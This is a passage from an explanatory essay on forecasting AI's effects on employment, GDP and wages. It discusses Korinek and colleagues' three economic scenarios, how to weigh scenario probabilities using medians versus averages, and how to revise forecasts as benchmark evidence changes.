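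Past technologies are poor evidence against this argument, because none of them could do a whole office job. Steady employment figures don't refute it either, because employment in a job may hold steady or grow while AI does 90% of the work, with little sign in the figures that AI is about to take over the rest. The argument is weakest on whether AI will be able to do those last tasks soon. It might for work with a clear brief, judging by the Remote Labor Index, on which AI agents went from completing 2.5% of freelance projects to 41.3% in 13 months. In OpenAI's data, agents completed about a third of researchers' longer tasks unaided, which suggests that AI will take longer to do all of a job in which a person has to decide what to do next.

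For the next two or three years, forecasts that assume slow adoption seem more likely to be right for most occupations. Jobs that consist of separate, well-specified projects are the most likely exceptions, because clients can switch to AI one project at a time without reorganising anything.

### Forecasting when abilities are uncertain

Forecasters who don't know what AI will be able to do can still predict what would happen in each of several scenarios. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this for the American economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They work with Anthropic, which has a stake in the subject, but they publish their assumptions. The results below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*.

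| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | almost unchanged | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The share of tasks in the first row is again how much AI can do multiplied by how far it has spread. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks and is used in 60% of those cases. Nine in ten of these uses replace a worker's effort instead of assisting it, and no new office tasks make up for the loss. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other occupations are 33.6% higher, because displaced office workers don't move quickly enough to relieve the shortage elsewhere. Readers who expect new office tasks to appear, as they did after earlier technologies, can change that assumption.

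Korinek and colleagues call these scenarios, not forecasts. To use them for planning, someone has to give them probabilities, and then the choice of summary makes a large difference. Suppose a finance ministry gives the modest scenario 60%, the substantial one 30% and the extreme one 10%. The median scenario is the modest one, with a GDP gain of 1.6%. The average is

0.6 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 8.3 + 0.1 × 32.4 = 6.7%

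which is more than four times as high. Almost half of it comes from a scenario that the ministry thinks has only one chance in ten. If it moves five percentage points of probability from the modest scenario to the extreme one, the average rises to 8.2%, while the median doesn't move at all. If the ministry keeps moving probability this way, the median stays put until the extreme scenario passes 20%, and then it moves only to the substantial one.

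The average across scenarios differs from the middle scenario's forecast when the outcomes are lopsided. In the Karger survey, economists forecast that labor force participation in 2050 would be 59.2% with slow AI progress, 57.0% with moderate progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. These forecasts are almost evenly spaced, and their average, weighted by the probabilities the economists gave each scenario, is 57.6%, close to the moderate scenario's 57.0%.

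Neither summary is enough for a decision about unemployment insurance. Averaging the three scenarios would imply a slightly larger fund, which would be too big in nine cases out of ten and far too small in the tenth. The ministry would do better to look for measures it could put in place now that expand only if needed, such as benefits that last longer when unemployment passes a set level.

Ranges within each scenario should be wide as well. For rapid progress, InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists' range for labour force participation in 2050 is 45.5% to 61.0%. The lower end would mean roughly 40 million fewer people in the labour force than the upper end. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that 11 million American workers may have to change occupation within a decade.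 Its range is 6 to 16 million, depending mostly on how fast firms adopt automation. A training agency could plan courses for 6 million people and arrange in advance how it would add places for more.

Forecasts of this kind also go out of date quickly. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, although that was only five problems out of 15, so the jump was smaller than it sounds. The slow scenario in the Karger survey may also be out of date soon. In that scenario, AI does half of day-long freelance software jobs by 2030. In November 2026 public models were already completing half of METR's tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours, although those tasks are tidier than a freelancer's.

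Revision works best when forecasters publish their inputs separately, because evidence about each input arrives at a different speed. Every new model provides evidence about abilities, business surveys provide evidence about adoption a few times a year, and evidence about wages and productivity comes after a long delay. A reader who thinks Acemoglu's exposed share should now be 50% can raise his estimate from 0.66% to 1.7% without changing the other inputs. If business surveys then show firms automating half of those tasks, the estimate rises to 3.6%, and readers can see that the old figure was too low before the productivity statistics arrive.
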